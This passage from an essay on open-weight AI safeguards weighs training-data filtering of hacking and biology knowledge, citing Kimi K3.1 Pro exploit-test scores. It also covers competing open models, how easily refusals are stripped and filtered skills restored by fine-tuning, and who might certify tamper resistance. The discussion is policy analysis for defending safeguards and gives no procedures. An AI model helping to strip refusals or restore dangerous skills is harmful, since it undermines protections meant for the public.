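O'Brien and colleagues reply that if a search tool can find the information, a person can find it too, so the model adds little. This is only partly convincing, because a model can also coach the user. However, a summary that contains the answer is the easiest possible case. Someone planning a weapon would have to know what to look for, judge which sources are right and combine many of them. Human experts search their own field better than novices do, and Casper and colleagues suspect that the same is true of models, though they know of no test on large ones. If they are right, filtering would still hinder an attacker who has a search engine but no expertise.

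### Why hacking is harder to remove than biology

Filtering training data works best on knowledge that appears in few texts and has few other uses. O'Brien and colleagues contrast precise scientific facts, which a model learns from a small part of its data, with tendencies such as rudeness, which it can show without any specific knowledge. Researchers who filtered out toxic writing got much less durable results.

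Hacking lies somewhere in between. It involves some specialised knowledge, but a person who understands how a program works already knows much of what they need to break it. Filtering out everything that helps with an attack would also remove much of what makes a model useful to programmers.

Moonshot AI provided the first large test in October 2026 with Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3. The company removed hacking-related material from the training data but kept general programming, as AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports. It also trained a similar version without these cuts. On its test of exploiting real software flaws, the unfiltered version solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks and the filtered one 81.0 per cent. K3 had solved 33.3 per cent, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking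 skills*. Filtering therefore prevented about a sixth of the improvement over K3:

(90.5 − 81.0) ÷ (90.5 − 33.3) ≈ 0.17

The other five-sixths of the improvement came without the hacking material, presumably because the model had become much better at programming and at long tasks. Filtering doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but an attacker who fails can often try again.

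This was a limited test of filtering. *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum, says Moonshot removed the data from the middle stage of training and from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks for rewards. But K3.1 Pro has the same base as K3 (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*), so it kept whatever K3 had learned about hacking in pretraining. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that an earlier filter would be harder to undo. An earlier filter might also do more harm to the model's ordinary programming ability, but nobody has measured that in a model of this size.

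K3 was much weaker at exploiting flaws than its general test results would suggest, which hints that hacking is more separable from general skill than these scores imply. One possible reason, according to The Decoder, is that Moonshot may have trained K3 largely on answers from Anthropic's Claude, whose safeguards block advanced hacking requests, so the answers would have contained little about hacking. (The White House's science adviser has accused Moonshot of copying Claude in this way.) But if a lack of hacking examples had held K3 back, K3.1 Pro should not have improved so much after Moonshot removed such examples from its training. General skill seems the more likely explanation for most of the gain.

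A filter also cannot distinguish attackers from defenders, so a hospital's security engineer who runs K3.1 Pro loses the same help in finding flaws as a criminal does. Maiwald and colleagues describe a technique that might ease this problem. During training, the developer confines dangerous knowledge to a small part of the model. The developer can then delete that part from the public version and offer the complete model to trusted users on its own servers.

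### When a stronger model is already available

Attackers don't have to use the model with the safeguard. On Moonshot's test, DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash solved 85.7 per cent of the tasks, more than the filtered K3.1 Pro. A criminal choosing between the two on this score would pick DeepSeek's, so the filter would make no difference.

The filter may still have been worthwhile. The better of the two open models scored 85.7. The unfiltered K3.1 Pro scored 90.5, while the filtered version did not exceed 85.7, which matches Moonshot's stated aim of not advancing the hacking ability available in open models. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirms that the weights came out in early November. Whether the filter remains effective now depends on how easily someone can restore the missing skill through further training.

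OpenAI also gave a lot of weight to the capabilities of existing open models. It found that another open model scored at or near the level of gpt-oss on most biology tests, and concluded that publishing gpt-oss would add little risk. This reasoning is sound for a single release, but Wallace and colleagues warn of its effect when every developer uses it. Suppose each new model is only 3 points better than the best one already published. After ten releases, the best open model is 30 points better, although each developer could truthfully say it had added little. A developer therefore also needs an absolute limit, above which it will not publish without a strong safeguard, whatever its rivals have done.

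### Whether a higher cost would reduce misuse

Supporters of built-in safeguards can accept that some people will break them. *The Open-Weight Problem*, an online essay, argues that removing a model's refusals is now so easy that almost any obstacle would be an improvement. Many people who might misuse a model have no experience of training one, no suitable data and little patience. Many would probably give up if they each had to restore the model's missing knowledge alone.

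The trouble is that they don't each have to do it. A drug maker has to convert every batch of resistant tablets, but one person can restore a model and give the result to everyone. Suppose that 200 people in the world have the skill and the data, and that each independently has a 1 per cent chance of publishing a restored copy:

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

On these invented figures, a restored copy would probably appear. If each person's chance of publishing one were 0.1 per cent, the chance of a copy appearing would fall to 18 per cent, so much depends on how many people want to publish one. Many harmless users dislike refusals, which helps to explain why Hugging Face hosts thousands of models without them. Far fewer people would want to restore knowledge of biological weapons and share it where the police could see it. Built-in ignorance of a narrow, dangerous subject may therefore last longer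 in practice than the low cost of undoing it suggests. This is less likely for hacking, since many security professionals would have an honest reason to restore the skill.

Researchers could test most of this by randomly giving volunteers of varying skill either a filtered or an unfiltered open model, with the same search tools, money and number of weeks. The volunteers could alter the model as they liked and would attempt a harmless task that needs the same kind of knowledge as a dangerous one. Researchers would then compare the share of each group that finished the task. If 20 per cent succeeded with the unfiltered model and 10 per cent with the filtered one, the study would need about 200 people in each group for a good chance of detecting the difference.

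A second study could measure how much work it takes to assemble the data, by asking an expert team to restore a model without a ready-made collection of texts and recording the hours they spend. Hosting sites could record how long after each release a restored copy appears and how many people download it. Casper and colleagues say it is still unclear whether tamper resistance can meaningfully hinder misuse at all. Except for gpt-oss, they knew of no leading open-weight model whose developer had reported testing it with hostile fine-tuning before release.

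### Who could require or certify a safeguard

Voluntary outside review has begun. METR (2025), a research group that evaluates AI models, examined OpenAI's methods before the release of gpt-oss and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI adopted nine and at least partly addressed all six that METR considered most urgent. For one of those six, it added training data that resembled a key biology test. But it did not publish the scores at which it would have rated the model High, so outsiders cannot check whether it applied its own standard.

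OpenAI also set the terms of the review. METR could recommend only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 working days, worked under a confidentiality agreement, and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. METR removed one passage at the company's request but did not change its conclusions. A certifier that others could rely on would need to choose its own tests and publish the result even if the developer objected.

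Government institutes are the obvious candidates to check these safeguards. UK AISI and CAISI tested K3 before its release, but they used the hosted version, and nobody can test tamper resistance fully without altering the weights. The developer would have to give the institute a copy or let its staff attack the weights on the developer's machines. An inspector also cannot tell from the finished weights what a company removed from its training data, so checking a claim about filtering requires either access to the training records or a test of what the model can relearn.

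The European Union has the firmest legal basis for requiring such tests, because its AI Act already requires developers to test models with systemic risk. *Beyond the Binary* notes that the Act's voluntary code of practice recommends that open-weight developers concentrate on safeguards before release, since monitoring is difficult afterwards. The European Commission could make hostile fine-tuning a normal part of the tests the Act requires. The US government's review plan leaves out American open-weight models, so a similar US requirement would need a change of policy.

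China could do more than either about models such as Kimi. AsiaOne reports that in October 2026 the government proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malicious software, and restricting exports of AI tools for finding software flaws. If officials applied such rules to published weights, Chinese developers would have a strong reason to filter out hacking skill, and a regulator could hold them to it. The proposal was still open for public comment when Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro.

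Hosting sites could ask for a test report before listing a very capable model, without a new law. A developer could go to another site but would lose some visibility, and business customers might begin to expect the report.

Certifiers should avoid a simple pass for "tamper-proof" models, since no known method would deserve it. An all-or-nothing standard also gives developers little reward for partial improvements, as with cold tablets. A useful certificate would state which ability the testers tried to restore, how far they got, and how much money, data and skilled work it took. It should also leave a wide safety margin, because attacks will improve and nobody can recall the weights after release.
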